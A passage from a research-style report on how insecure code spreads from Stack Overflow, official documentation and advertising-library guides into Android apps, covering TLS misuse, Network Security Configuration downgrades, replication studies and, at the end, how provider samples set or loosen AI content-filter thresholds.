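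The 14 percent of apps with insecure TLS snippets in 2016 can't be compared directly with the 3 percent that failed in 2025, because the two studies measured different things. Fischer and colleagues looked for code inside apps, whereas Yang and colleagues intercepted live connections. Pourali and colleagues did both for one kind of code, the calls that replace the default certificate check. About 20 percent of the Google Play apps they studied contained such calls, but only 3 percent used them during the tests. Some of the unused calls may run only after a user logs in, which an automated test often can't do, and some may never run.

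Apps that are actually vulnerable tend to stay that way. Yang and colleagues picked 100 vulnerable apps and tested old versions going back five years. During that time, developers fixed the problem in only 13 percent of the apps, and the median app had been vulnerable for 1,384 days.

### Better evidence from links in C++ and Python code

Programmers who copy from Stack Overflow sometimes link to the post in a comment beside the code, which is much stronger evidence of copying than a resemblance. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi et al.) found 99 vulnerable C++ snippets on Stack Overflow that had spread to 2,859 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

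In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) review 42 studies of this kind and list Verdi and colleagues' among those that found the weaknesses by hand and used links to trace reuse. A count based on links misses anyone who copies without giving credit, so the true spread is probably wider. But many GitHub projects are exercises or abandoned experiments that never ship, so while the 2,859 projects are good evidence that people copy vulnerable code, they can't be added to a count of released apps.

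In *Snakes in Paradise?*, Rahman and colleagues took 10,861 Stack Overflow questions that programmers had linked to from Python files on GitHub and searched all the answers for risky commands. In 18.1 percent of the questions, at least one answer contained insecure code. Among accepted answers, which the asker has marked as solving the problem, 9.8 percent contained insecure code. By far the most common fault was code injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a program.

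The Python study did not examine what the programmers had copied. A link to a question shows that somebody found the page useful, but one question can have a dozen answers, and everybody may have skipped the insecure one. Votes and trust affect which answer programmers use, but the study can't show how.

### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

People keep adding answers to Stack Overflow and editing old ones, but most studies of its code rely on a copy of the site from one date. Jallow and Bugiel repeated six of the 42 studies with newer data, and four gave significantly different results. The other two, whose findings held, were both about Java cryptography and TLS. One was the study of 1.3 million apps, and the other was a follow-up by Fischer and others on steering developers toward safer snippets.

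Jallow and Bugiel first reproduced the Python study's original numbers from its original data. With newer data, the share of questions with an insecure answer fell from 18.1 to 4.9 percent, but the number of snippets with code injection rose from 2,319 to 5,734, so whether Python advice became safer depends on the measure used. The newer sample also had 72,202 answers instead of 44,966, but fewer than half as many snippets. Ordinary editing is unlikely to have removed so much code, so the different results may not simply reflect changes on the site.

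The method also changed when Jallow and Bugiel repeated a study of C and C++ snippets by Zhang and colleagues, who had concluded that revisions tend to make snippets safer. In the original study, 41.8 percent of the weak snippets that people had revised three or more times had improved, compared with only 7.4 percent in the repeat. The number of weak snippets rose by 157.5 percent, although the number of snippets long enough to study grew by only 29.5 percent. But Jallow and Bugiel had to drop a program that recognizes C++ code, because the old version was no longer available. They also used a newer version of the scanner that looks for weaknesses, which may have found existing weaknesses that the older version missed.

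Another of the four concerned a tool by Hong and colleagues that detects insecure posts from their editing history. Hong and colleagues had reported 12,458 insecure posts, and the repeat flagged 30,343. But when Jallow and Bugiel fixed several bugs in the tool and ran it on the original study's version of the data, it flagged 26,550, so the newer data raised the count by only 14 percent. They also checked samples of the flagged posts by hand and found that just 11 percent were insecure, against 91 percent in the original study. They attribute the differences to changes in Stack Overflow. Since the tool flagged more than twice as many posts as Hong and colleagues had reported on the same data, a problem with the tool seems at least as likely.

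The last result that changed hardly matters for security. Campos and colleagues had reported that all 336,643 JavaScript snippets broke at least one coding rule, but the replication found nine that broke none. Most of the violations were stylistic, such as a missing semicolon.

Jallow and Bugiel could not rerun the two Java studies to check whether their results still hold. One of the programs used in the original search no longer works, they could not install another, and Fischer and colleagues had never released their classifier. Jallow and Bugiel instead checked whether anyone had since edited the snippets that the original researchers labeled.

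The files from the 2016 search didn't record which post each snippet came from, and Jallow and Bugiel could trace only 2,370 snippets, or 59 percent. Only nine of those changed from insecure to secure over seven years. In the follow-up's larger set of 16,343 snippets, eight labels changed in five years. The insecure snippets therefore mostly stayed online uncorrected. Jallow and Bugiel suspect that few readers know enough about cryptography to fix them.

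Meanwhile, people had added 24,767 answers on similar topics, nearly as many as there had been before, and nobody has labeled those. Jallow and Bugiel also didn't search any apps. "Stable" here means only that most of the old labels they could trace are still correct, so a new search might not find insecure snippets in 15 percent of apps.

The replication should lower confidence in this field's percentages more than in its basic finding, that developers paste insecure code and release it. A different scanner or a newer copy of the site can change a result severalfold, and much of the software behind the original results is lost or broken. The basic finding has better support, from the interviews and from the links that programmers leave in their own files. The only estimate of the share of Android apps affected in this way dates from 2016 and ranges from 1.2 to 15 percent. The lower figure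 excludes the empty trust manager and may be too low, since some developers surely did paste that snippet. Fifteen percent is almost certainly too high as a count of copies from Stack Overflow.

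## Why do developers take the insecure answer, and does official documentation change that?

Developers can see within seconds whether a pasted snippet works, but nothing on the screen shows whether it is secure. An empty trust manager and a correct fix both clear the certificate error and let the page load, and the two apps behave identically unless someone attacks the network. To notice the difference, a developer would have to simulate an attack, for instance by connecting the app to a server with a bad certificate.

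Without such a test, many developers misjudge their own code. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues asked 256 Python developers to write encryption code for an imaginary app whose users might have their phones seized and hacked. Afterwards the developers rated the security of their code, and in 78 of 396 working solutions (20 percent) they wrongly believed it was secure. Solutions with pasted code had about three times the odds of working. Pasting probably made little difference to security, since the researchers' best-fitting model of security left it out.

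Certificate validation was the hardest task. Of the 107 developers given it, 22 percent wrote a check that ran, and none of those checks was secure.

### An experiment with four sources of help

The same team had earlier run a laboratory experiment, first published in 2016, to test whether a developer's source of help affects the security of the code (described in Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017). They recruited 54 people around Washington, D.C., and in two German university towns. All had taken an Android course or developed apps for at least a year, and had passed a short quiz. Most were students, but 14 worked or had recently worked as programmers.

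One group could use only Stack Overflow and another only the official Android documentation. A third had two books, one of them about Android security, and the fourth could use anything. Participants then had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks on a half-finished app that tracked where its users spent their time:

- Switch a connection from HTTP to HTTPS, although the server's certificate had the wrong name and caused an error. The insecure solution was to accept any name or any certificate.
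- Let other apps by the same developer use one of the app's services. The insecure solution opened the service to every app on the phone.
- Save the user's login name and password. The insecure solution put them where other apps could read them.
- Make a button dial customer support. The insecure solution asked for permission to place calls, which the task didn't require.

The instructions did not mention security. The researchers had checked that each source contained a secure solution to every task. They scored a solution for security only if it worked.

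| Source of help | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 | 86% |

The Stack Overflow group solved 67 percent of its tasks and the documentation group solved only 40 percent, but the documentation group's working code was secure much more often. Both differences were statistically significant. Acar and colleagues conclude that official documentation is secure but hard to use, while Stack Overflow is easier to use but often leads to insecure code.

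The two groups were about the same size, and each produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. The documentation group produced far fewer solutions that worked but were insecure, because it left most of its tasks unsolved. In real work, a developer who is stuck usually keeps trying. Almost everyone in the documentation group said they would have done better with other resources, and many wanted Stack Overflow or a search engine.

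People in the documentation group often knew what to do but couldn't turn it into code. People in the Stack Overflow group searched for the error message and usually found a snippet that worked. Some pasted code they knew was insecure, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" before using the snippet.

The free-choice group is the closest to ordinary practice. Everyone in it opened the official documentation, and all but one person opened Stack Overflow. Most of them visited documentation pages more than all other pages combined, but as time ran out they often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow. Their results were closer to the Stack Overflow group's than to the documentation group's, and a third of their working solutions were still insecure.

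Participants brought up security less often than the tasks called for. The researchers asked them to think aloud, but in 79 percent of tasks participants never mentioned it. Only four people typed "secure" or "security" into a search. The professionals completed a median of three tasks, compared with two for the others, but their working code was no more secure. The study included only 14 professionals, so this is weak evidence about experienced developers in general.

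The books did well on both measures, so the same source can help developers write code that works and is secure. But the researchers had picked the books, and only one person in the free-choice group opened one.

The experiment may exaggerate how readily people take shortcuts, because participants were working under time pressure on an app that wasn't theirs. Before pasting a snippet, one remarked that you shouldn't do this in a real app. Yet several of the developers Fahl and colleagues interviewed had also meant their insecure code to be temporary, and then released it. The documentation group's 86 percent may also overstate how well that group did, since it leaves out unfinished tasks. On the HTTPS task, 20 participants mentioned security aloud, and nine of them later gave up. Still, many of the mistakes made in the experiment also turned up in a random sample of 200,000 apps, according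 to Mazurek's *You Get Where You're Looking for*, a summary of the original paper.

Participants opened 139 Stack Overflow threads, of which 41 were relevant to the tasks. Twenty of those had ready-to-use code, which was all insecure in ten threads, all secure in seven, and mixed in three. Mazurek wrote in a summary that 17 percent of the 139 threads had secure snippets, but that percentage matches the seven all-secure threads out of the 41 relevant ones.

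### What votes and reputation say about security

A developer who can't judge a snippet might trust other people's judgment of it. Stack Overflow offers several signs of approval: readers' votes, the asker's accepted mark, and the reputation points that users earn when others vote for their posts.

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) checked whether any of these signs point to secure code. They used clone detection to find Java snippets that appeared in more than one answer, then labeled them by hand. This produced 953 groups of similar security snippets, with 1,802 secure snippets and 1,319 insecure ones. The snippets came from 1,429 answers, and 45 percent of those answers were insecure, rising to 70 percent among answers about TLS.

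The researchers found no significant difference between the scores of insecure and secure answers when they compared the ranking of individual answers (p = 0.97). Insecure answers had a higher average score, 14 votes compared with 5, but a few very popular answers can raise an average without changing the typical score.

Insecure answers also appeared in threads with nearly twice as many views on average. This difference was statistically significant but tiny. The researchers measured its size with Cliff's delta, which compares every insecure answer with every secure one:

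δ = P(insecure answer has more views) − P(secure answer has more views)

The delta was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every insecure answer had more views than every secure one. Leaving ties aside, if you picked one answer of each kind at random, the insecure one would have more views 55 percent of the time. So votes and views do little to lead readers to insecure answers, but they don't help readers avoid them either.

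The accepted mark doesn't help readers avoid insecure answers either. Askers had accepted 38 percent of the secure answers and 37 percent of the insecure ones. A reader who used only accepted answers would get insecure code 45 percent of the time, the same as a reader who ignored the mark.

Users with high reputation may be slightly less likely to give insecure answers. Of the 208 answers from users with at least 20,000 reputation points, 34 percent were insecure, compared with 47 percent of answers from everyone else. But part of that gap could come from the topics these users chose. On TLS, the people who gave insecure answers had slightly more points on average than those who gave secure ones, though the difference was not significant. Users can earn points on any subject. One Android expert with 17,700 points had posted nine insecure snippets, apparently without knowing they were insecure.

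Checking whether several answers agree doesn't help either. The largest group of insecure snippets had 32 near-copies of code that trusts every certificate, and askers had accepted 13 of the answers containing them. For 25 of the 32, neither the answer nor the comments mentioned the danger.

Threads that discuss the danger can still be popular. In the laboratory study, the relevant threads that discussed security had a median of 16 votes, compared with 3 for the rest. Popular threads have more readers, so someone is more likely to point out a flaw. These figures don't show whether readers heed warnings. Researchers have tested that separately by adding warnings to Stack Overflow answers.

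The 45 percent figure applies to repeated Java snippets that use security libraries, not to Stack Overflow as a whole. Rahman and colleagues found insecure practices in only 7.1 percent of the Python answers they studied, which covered all kinds of subjects.

### How developers explain the code they copied

Most developers who copy insecure code seem to realize that forum code can be dangerous, Bai, Akgul and Mazurek found in *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums*. They searched GitHub for projects whose code closely matched insecure encryption snippets from Stack Overflow, then invited the projects' developers to take part in a study of code reuse, without mentioning security. From 2,257 invitations they got 133 completed surveys, and they interviewed 15 of the respondents.

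Of the 104 survey respondents who gave a usable answer about how they judge forum code, about half said they tried to understand it, looked for good coding practice or wrote tests. These methods are better at catching bugs than security weaknesses. A typical test of encryption code checks that decrypting an encrypted message returns the original, and the code will pass even if its key is published on Stack Overflow.

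Another 20 people just ran the code. "I try them out, if they work, I use them," one wrote. Seventeen said they rarely or never used forum code directly, although the researchers had contacted them because their code matched a forum post. Some matches may have been wrong, or a colleague may have pasted the code, but some people were probably embarrassed to admit using forum code.

Twelve interviewees said they had consulted forums for the project, and only four of them had thought about security when they did. When Bai and colleagues asked how the flaw had got in, eight of the 15 said security hadn't been a priority and four said they hadn't known enough. Some thought security was the job of someone else, such as a company's security department or an outside service.

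Seven developers said the flaw didn't matter in their project. One sold a game-cheating program and used encryption only to create an identifier for each subscriber, so he could see who was sharing a subscription. He argued that nobody would gain anything by cracking it. He may have been right, though people who have just heard about a flaw in their code have a reason to play it down.

None of the 15 had heard about the flaw before the interview. Afterwards two fixed it, one deleted the project, one closed his GitHub account and 11 did nothing. Similarly, Fahl and colleagues warned 78 app developers, and only 21 of the apps were fixed three months later.

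Bai and colleagues had no comparison group of developers who copy from forums safely, so they can't tell whether these habits lead to insecure code or are just common. About 6 percent of invitations led to a completed survey. People who are careless about security may have been less willing to reply, or more defensive when they did.

### Do secure examples in documentation work?

Developers who want working code in a hurry won't get much from a manual that only describes functions. For *Why do they ask?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019) read 1,000 posts and collected 319 questionnaires about Android programming. They found that users mostly want to know how to use a function, while the official documentation mainly describes what the function does.

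One remedy is to publish secure code that developers can paste. Mindermann and Wagner (2018) built a website for this purpose, CryptoExamples, which they describe in *Usability and Security Effects of Code Examples on Crypto APIs*. The site's examples are short and complete, and its rules require tests and an expert review. They tested the site by asking 58 students to add encryption to a Java program. All could search the web, but half also had the site open in their browser. That half had a 73 percent higher completion rate, and an automatic scanner gave 66 percent fewer security warnings about their code.

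Mindermann and Wagner (2020), in *Fluid Intelligence Doesn't Matter!*, found a larger effect in a second experiment, with 76 students. Students with the examples completed an average of 84 percent of the task within the time limit, compared with 37 percent for the others. Among those who used Java's standard library, the average number of security bugs fell from 3.28 to 0.33. The students couldn't paste any example without substantial changes, but those who scored higher on a reasoning test were no better at the task. Mindermann and Wagner conclude that an example has to resemble the task closely, down to the individual steps, and that abstract examples don't help much.

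In both experiments, the examples made code more likely to work and to be secure. The trade-off between Stack Overflow and official documentation is therefore avoidable, and seems to arise when the easy code is in one place and the safe advice is in another.

The size of the effect is less certain. Mindermann and Wagner were testing their own website, on beginners, with a single task that its examples suited well. They had also vetted the examples with automatic scanners, so it isn't surprising that code based on them did well when a scanner checked it. After the second experiment, they moved some students between groups according to whether they had used the site. Students who found it without help may have been better at searching, in which case some of the measured benefit would be due to that skill rather than the examples.

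The harm from bad examples can be as great as the benefit from good ones. In the study of 256 Python developers, Acar and colleagues found that clear documentation and examples helped people write working code but did not make that code more secure. The official documentation for PyCrypto, a popular library, included an example that used AES in the weak ECB mode, and PyCrypto users produced the least secure code of any group.

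Sources outside the documentation also influence developers' choices. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an obsolete cipher, although the library's documentation recommended AES. Nine of them named blog or forum posts that contained insecure snippets. Another library, M2Crypto, had no examples in its documentation, but the first search results for it used AES, and none of its users chose an insecure cipher.

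Developers can misuse even a secure example if it doesn't explain which parts matter. One library's documentation showed how to turn a password into an encryption key using a salt, a random value that stops attackers from preparing their guesses in advance. The example generated a new salt each time but didn't explain why. Users of that library replaced it with a fixed value more often than users of the other libraries did. The code works just as well with a fixed salt when developers try it, so they had no reason to notice the problem.

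Examples may also work better if developers don't have to look for them. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) changed PyCrypto to display a secure replacement whenever someone ran insecure code. Of the developers who saw this advice, 73 percent fixed their code. But some makers of Android libraries tell developers in their guides to weaken a security setting.

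### Examples in AI providers' guides

Developers who copy code from an AI provider's guide are most likely to paste the sample request. Google's Cloud page about content filters includes several, and those for Python, Go and Node.js set all four adjustable filters to the strictest level. The filters are off by default on recent Gemini models, so a developer who pastes one of these samples gets more protection than the default provides.

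Another sample on the page, for the command-line tool curl, sends the word "Hello!" with a different threshold for each filter. The filter for sexually explicit content is off, the one for hate speech is at its strictest, and the other two are in between. Google doesn't explain the choice, but the most likely reason is to show the range of values. Anyone who pastes the sample gets the same mix, whether they are building a homework helper for children or a tool for crime writers. The sample uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the sexually explicit filter is already off by default, so turning it off changes nothing.

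A shorter sample sets the filter for dangerous content to BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH. Google comments that this will block most content classified as dangerous, which makes a loose setting sound stricter than its name does.

Some of Google's samples show loose settings without any explanation of when they are justified. The page advises developers to choose thresholds that suit their use case and business, but doesn't explain how. Anthropic's advice on bypass mode and the Diffusers library's warning about public services are more specific. A few pages can't show what is typical of AI documentation, or what developers do after reading them.

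Better examples may also not help as much with AI filters as they did with encryption. Almost every app should use a random salt, but no single filter threshold suits every app. Each example would have to address a particular problem in a particular kind of app. For Ines's clinic, an example could loosen the self-harm filter on patients' messages without changing the filter on the model's responses.

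Developers also notice a filter that is too strict sooner than one that is too loose. Over-blocking shows up as soon as they test an ordinary message, as it does with the insults to the universe in Google's strict samples. A loose filter causes no trouble until someone sends or receives something harmful. A provider could address this by adding a second test to its examples, with a message that the filter should still block. Developers who pasted the example would then see whether both the app and its protection work.

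## What happened when Android replaced TLS code with a configuration file?

In August 2016 Google let Android developers change an app's TLS rules in a short configuration file, without writing any code. Two years later it changed the default so that apps built for Android 9 could not send unencrypted traffic unless their developers allowed it. By the spring of 2020, developers had allowed it in nearly half of the apps built for Android 9 or later.

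Android's configuration file is the closest well-measured parallel to AI safety settings. As with Azure's content filters, there was a short, official way to loosen a protective default, and developers who had trouble with the default could easily find instructions for doing so. The file also ships inside the app, where researchers can read it.

### What the file controls

The Network Security Configuration (NSC), which some papers call the Network Security Policy, lets a developer declare which connections an app should accept, and Android's own code does the checking. Fahl and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2013 because developers who wrote their own certificate checks often got them wrong.

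According to Android Developers' *Network security configuration*, the file can contain rules for the whole app and separate rules for particular domains. These are its main switches:

- The cleartext switch (cleartextTrafficPermitted) allows or blocks cleartext, chiefly plain HTTP. Anyone on the same Wi-Fi network can read cleartext or change it.
- The trust anchors are the certificate authorities the app believes. A developer can choose the ones that come with the phone, the ones its user has added, or a certificate packed into the app.
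- Pins tie a domain to particular keys, so that the app rejects every other certificate for that domain.
- Debug overrides apply only while the developer is testing. Android ignores them in a released app.

Debug overrides would have solved Ines's first problem. She could have listed her test server's self-signed certificate there, and the released app would have used normal validation without her having to remember to change anything.

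The file can't repair bad code, though. An empty trust manager can still make an app's pins useless. The cleartext rule also works only if the app's networking library enforces it. *Towards HTTPS Everywhere on Android* (Possemato and Fratantonio, 2020) tested ten popular networking libraries against 72 generated policies. Three sent HTTP traffic even when the policy forbade it, and tens of thousands of apps used those three.

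### How the defaults got stricter

Android chooses the default by looking at the version an app targets, which is the version its developer declares it was built for.

| Android version the app targets | Cleartext | Certificate authorities the app trusts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or earlier | Allowed | Preinstalled and user-added |
| 7 to 8.1 | Allowed | Preinstalled only |
| 9 or later | Blocked | Preinstalled only |

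The change in Android 7, released in August 2016, protects people from someone who can get hold of their phone, such as an abusive partner who adds a certificate to read the owner's encrypted traffic. The change in Android 9, released in August 2018, protects them from anyone on the network.

Buying a new phone doesn't make an old app safer, because the app still targets an older version of Android. Google addressed this by requiring new apps on Google Play to target Android 9 or later from August 2019, and updates to do the same from November 1. Apps whose developers had stopped updating them kept the old default. Gemini's filter defaults also depended on a version number, but the newer version had looser defaults.

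Developers who want to allow HTTP again can use the NSC or set a single attribute, usesCleartextTraffic, in the manifest, the file where every app declares its basic properties. Google added the attribute in 2015 "to prevent accidental unencrypted connections" (Android Developers Blog, 2018). But it can also allow unencrypted connections, and Android 9 gave developers a reason to use it that way.

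### What developers did with it

In *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021) examined 1,335,322 free Google Play apps that had been updated since the NSC came out. Of these, 99,212 had a custom file, and 88,174 of those (88.87 percent) used it to downgrade security. The true share is probably a little higher, because the researchers couldn't analyze 2,812 of the apps. Most of the downgrades turned HTTP back on. In 8,606 apps, some of which also allowed HTTP, the file restored trust in user-added certificates. Only 663 apps used pins, although the file had made pinning much easier.

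The 89 percent is easy to misread because developers who are happy with the default have no reason to write a file, so those who write one mostly want something the default forbids. Counts of safety settings in public AI code will have the same problem, because developers who keep a default often leave nothing to count.

A better question is how many of the apps that got the stricter default gave it up. Oltrogge and colleagues had 565,910 apps that targeted Android 9 or later:

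| What the app did | Apps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed HTTP in the NSC | 84,060 | 14.9% |
| Allowed HTTP with the manifest attribute | 174,369 | 30.8% |
| Neither | 307,481 | 54.3% |

About 46 percent of the apps gave up at least part of the protection. Developers used the one-line attribute, which can only allow HTTP for all domains, twice as often as the file. Of those who used the file, about a third limited the exception to particular domains.

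The default still had a large effect. Among the 769,412 apps that targeted earlier versions, where developers had to opt in to protection, at most 2,351 (0.3 percent) blocked HTTP for even one domain, compared with 54 percent where protection was the default. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because apps with an old target are often unmaintained, but neglect can't explain much of a difference that size.

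Google reported a much better result. Bonné and Brubaker (2019) wrote in *An Update on Android TLS Adoption* that 90 percent of apps targeting Android 9 or later blocked cleartext by default, but they don't explain how they counted. They might have included apps that allow HTTP for one domain, but that can't account for the whole difference, because 41 percent of the apps in Oltrogge and colleagues' sample allowed HTTP everywhere.

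A second sample supports the less favorable figure. Possemato and Fratantonio collected 125,419 of the most-installed apps in the summer of 2019. Between April and June 2020, after the Android 9 target had become mandatory for updates, they managed to download 108,542 of them again. Of these, 65,722 targeted Android 9 or later. Only 35,789 apps in the whole sample blocked all cleartext traffic, so at least 29,933 of the 65,722, again 46 percent, did not.

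Across the whole second download, two-thirds of the apps still allowed cleartext. Most of them, 42,353 out of 72,753, did so because they targeted an older version of Android. A stricter default takes a long time to reach software that is already released.

The timing suggests that developers turned to the NSC because the new default had broken something, which fits a chain of spread that starts with an error. Oltrogge and colleagues found few custom files from before early 2019, a few months after Android 9 came out, and 92 percent of the files they analyzed were in apps that targeted Android 9 or later.

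### Some of the downgrades were unnecessary

Oltrogge and colleagues found 8,935 apps that allowed HTTP for particular domains whose servers also offered HTTPS. The domains included google.com (240 apps) and facebook.com (172 apps). The servers sent the same content over both protocols, and most redirected visitors from HTTP to HTTPS.

The redirects may explain how this happened. Suppose Ines's app shows a map from an address that begins with "http://". Under the old default, the server redirected the app to the HTTPS version and the map appeared. Android 9 blocks the first request, so the map disappears. Changing the address to "https://" would bring it back. Allowing cleartext for that domain would too, but then an attacker on the network could answer the first request before the real server does, and the app would never be redirected to HTTPS.

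Oltrogge and colleagues conclude that such downgrades are usually unnecessary, but their data don't support so broad a claim. The 8,935 apps are about a quarter of those that named domains, and the researchers had no domains to test in apps that allowed HTTP everywhere. They also tested the servers after developers had written the exceptions, and some servers may have added HTTPS in between.

An app that allows HTTP doesn't necessarily use it. If every server it contacts uses HTTPS, the downgrade does no harm unless somebody adds an insecure address by mistake, which Android would no longer block. Oltrogge and colleagues installed 40 apps that allowed HTTP and watched their traffic. Of 20 chosen at random, 13 sent user data over HTTP. This was mostly advertising and tracking data, but a smart-home app and a school app sent usernames and passwords. The other 20 were chosen because they contained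 HTTP addresses with words like "login", and 11 of them sent login details in cleartext. Because the second group was selected for likely problems, only the first can indicate how ordinary apps behave, and a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate.

Professional developers made these downgrades too. WhatsApp, YouTube and Gmail all allowed cleartext traffic. Some apps have good reasons to allow it, such as a web browser that people use to visit old sites. But many apps could have used a narrower exception, and some developers clearly hadn't thought about the configuration file at all.

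### Dummy domains as evidence of copying

Possemato and Fratantonio looked for copying by grouping the 8,727 NSC files in their 2019 sample. Two files went into the same group if they contained the same elements and values, in any order. This produced 271 groups and left 1,543 files that matched no other. The researchers then replaced every domain, certificate hash and date with a placeholder and grouped the files again, so that files with the same rules would match even if the rules applied to different domains. This time, only 311 files matched no other.

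The biggest group contained 1,595 apps whose files did nothing except allow cleartext everywhere. The same rule also appeared in 2,215 apps with other kinds of files. (The paper gives a total of 4,174, but these two counts add up to 3,810.) Only 156 apps used the file to block cleartext everywhere.

Like the empty trust managers, these identical files are weak evidence of copying, because anyone who wants to allow cleartext traffic everywhere has to write the same few lines.

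Provenance markers, like the odd passwords in some Stack Overflow snippets, are much stronger evidence of copying. The best one comes from MoPub, an advertising library that more than 19,000 apps used at the time. MoPub's guide told developers to add an NSC file that allowed cleartext, and its sample file blocked cleartext only for example.com and cdn.example2.com. The first is a placeholder name for documentation, so an ordinary app has no reason to connect to it. MoPub presumably meant developers to replace both names with their own.

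Oltrogge and colleagues found this snippet in 1,609 apps, with the dummy domains unchanged. Developers who independently decided to allow cleartext wouldn't also have decided to protect example.com, so the snippet must have come from MoPub's guide, either directly or through something that reproduced it, such as a tutorial or an older project.

The 1,609 apps are a minimum, because copying can't be detected if the developer deleted the dummy lines. They are also less than 2 percent of the apps whose NSC files allowed cleartext. The dummy lines prove that copying happens in released apps, but they can't show that it accounts for most of the downgrades.

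Dummy domains can also make developers look more careful than they are. Among apps that targeted versions before Android 9, 151 had NSC files that blocked cleartext for particular domains. The most common domains in those files were example.com and cdn.example2.com, with 76 apps each, so in about half of the 151 apps the block was probably left over from MoPub's sample.

Possemato and Fratantonio also found example.com in the configuration files of 99 apps, and they traced such files to Google's developer site and Stack Overflow. Some of the files pinned certificates for example.com, and others contained a fake pin made of the letter B repeated 44 times. These lines don't weaken an app, but they may lead its developer to believe that pinning is working. The example in Google's guide still has pins that expired on January 1, 2018.

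### What advertising companies told developers to do

MoPub wasn't unusual. Possemato and Fratantonio read the documentation for 29 of the most popular advertising libraries, and where it didn't mention the NSC, they looked at the sample app instead. Twelve of the 29 required developers to change their network settings.

Of the 12, only Facebook asked for a narrow exception. Its library needed cleartext for 127.0.0.1, the address a phone uses to connect to itself, so that traffic never leaves the phone. Possemato and Fratantonio found this rule in 1,113 apps. In Oltrogge and colleagues' larger sample, 11,689 apps allowed cleartext for 127.0.0.1, far more than for any other domain, though some of those developers may have added it for testing. Developers therefore seem to copy a narrow exception as readily as a broad one when a guide includes it.

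The other 11 required cleartext for the whole app, and none explained the risk. Some offered a complete sample manifest to paste, which included the cleartext attribute without saying what it did. One, from DU Apps, misleadingly described the change as "required for target SDK 28", Google's number for Android 9, which had just started blocking cleartext by default. Two of the 11, Appodeal and HeyZap, also suggested trusting user-added certificates, although neither library supplied a certificate or asked anyone to install one.

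An advertising company's setup guide is harder for a developer to ignore than a bad answer on a forum, because ignoring the guide may mean losing income. The developer also does business with the company, so it is natural to assume that somebody there has checked the advice.

The companies had a reason to ask for a change. When an app requests an ad, advertisers bid for the space, and the winning ad may come from the advertiser's own server. The library's maker can't list those servers in advance or be sure they all use HTTPS. Yet the makers of 17 of the 29 libraries asked for no change, including Google, whose AdMob is by far the most widely used.

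Possemato and Fratantonio tested whether MoPub needed the HTTP access it asked for by recording its connections in one popular game, Hunter Assassin, over ten sessions of ten minutes. The library contacted 83 domains and used HTTPS for all but one, a MoPub server that delivered a single image over HTTP. The test covered only one game, and 100 minutes might have been too short to catch a rare ad sent over HTTP, but it suggests that developers were giving up the protection for their whole app to allow very little HTTP traffic.

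Possemato and Fratantonio argue that the NSC is partly to blame because it lets developers make exceptions for domains but not for libraries. They modified Android so that a developer can allow cleartext for the advertising library and keep the rest of the app protected. The change took fewer than 30 lines of code. Some AI filters already allow narrow exceptions. Gemini's thresholds are set per request, so a developer can loosen them for one feature of an app without changing the others.

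### How much did the instructions matter?

If these guides were the main reason for the downgrades, apps with one of the 11 libraries should allow cleartext much more often than apps without. Possemato and Fratantonio compared the two groups using a program that detects libraries inside apps. In the 2019 sample, they looked only at apps that had an NSC file or the manifest attribute.

| Apps in the 2019 sample | Allowed cleartext | Did not | Share that allowed it |
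|---|---|---|---|
| With one of the libraries | 2,891 | 339 | 89.5% |
| Without | 10,956 | 2,138 | 83.7% |

Apps with a library allowed cleartext more often than the others, by less than six percentage points. If the 3,230 apps with a library had allowed it at the same rate as the others, about 2,703 would have done so. In fact 2,891 did, so the libraries can be linked to about 188 extra apps, out of the 13,847 that allowed cleartext.

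This comparison probably understates how important the libraries were. It excluded apps without any network settings, and many apps had none because nothing had prompted their developers to add them. If a library's guide prompted a developer to write a file, the comparison misses that effect because it only covers developers who had already written one.

The 2020 sample avoids this problem by including every app. In that sample, 75.7 percent of the apps with an advertising library allowed cleartext, compared with 66.2 percent of those without, and the same calculation gives about 914 extra apps out of 72,753. But most of the apps that allowed cleartext did so only through the old default. If apps with advertising libraries get updates more often, fewer of them would still have had that default, and the real effect of the guides would be larger than this estimate.

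The detection program also missed some libraries, especially in apps whose developers had disguised the code, so some apps in the "without" group had one. This narrows the gap further. Apps that carry ads may also differ from those that don't in other ways, such as how many outside servers they use. The comparison therefore can't show how many downgrades the guides caused.

The library guides can't fully explain which apps allowed cleartext. Most apps that allowed it showed no sign of any of these libraries, so their developers must have had other reasons, such as a company server without HTTPS or a forum answer about the error. In 2020, about a quarter of the apps with a library didn't allow cleartext, although the guide had told their developers to.

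In February 2026, Android Developers' *The first beta of Android 17* announced that apps targeting Android 17 could no longer use the one-line attribute to allow cleartext without an NSC file. Android 17 was reaching Pixel phones by June, according to Android Authority's *4 security upgrades in Android 17 you didn't know about* (2026), but that month Google's page on the release, Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, still described the attribute's deprecation as a plan for "a future release". Once the change applies, developers who want HTTP will have to write an NSC file, where they can name the domains that need it, but they will still be able to allow it everywhere with one line. Google's guide to the NSC includes that line ready to copy, beneath a note that developers should avoid it whenever possible.

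## Do recipes for loosening AI filters spread the same way?

MoPub's dummy domains proved that developers had copied its sample configuration into released apps. Nobody seems to have found comparable proof for an AI setting. Developers ask how to turn AI filters off and can easily find guides that show them how, but there is less evidence for each later step in the spread of these settings. Several studies from 2026 look at agent settings in public code, and two count loosened permissions. None traces a setting to a tutorial, and there appears to be no published count of loosened content filters.

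### What developers ask for

Google runs a forum for Gemini developers that shows how often people have opened each thread. These are some of the threads about turning filters off:

| Thread | Last activity | Views |
|---|---|---|
| How can I turn off all safety filters? | November 2024 | 2,584 |
| How can i turn off safty for my Gemini Api | August 2024 | 1,786 |
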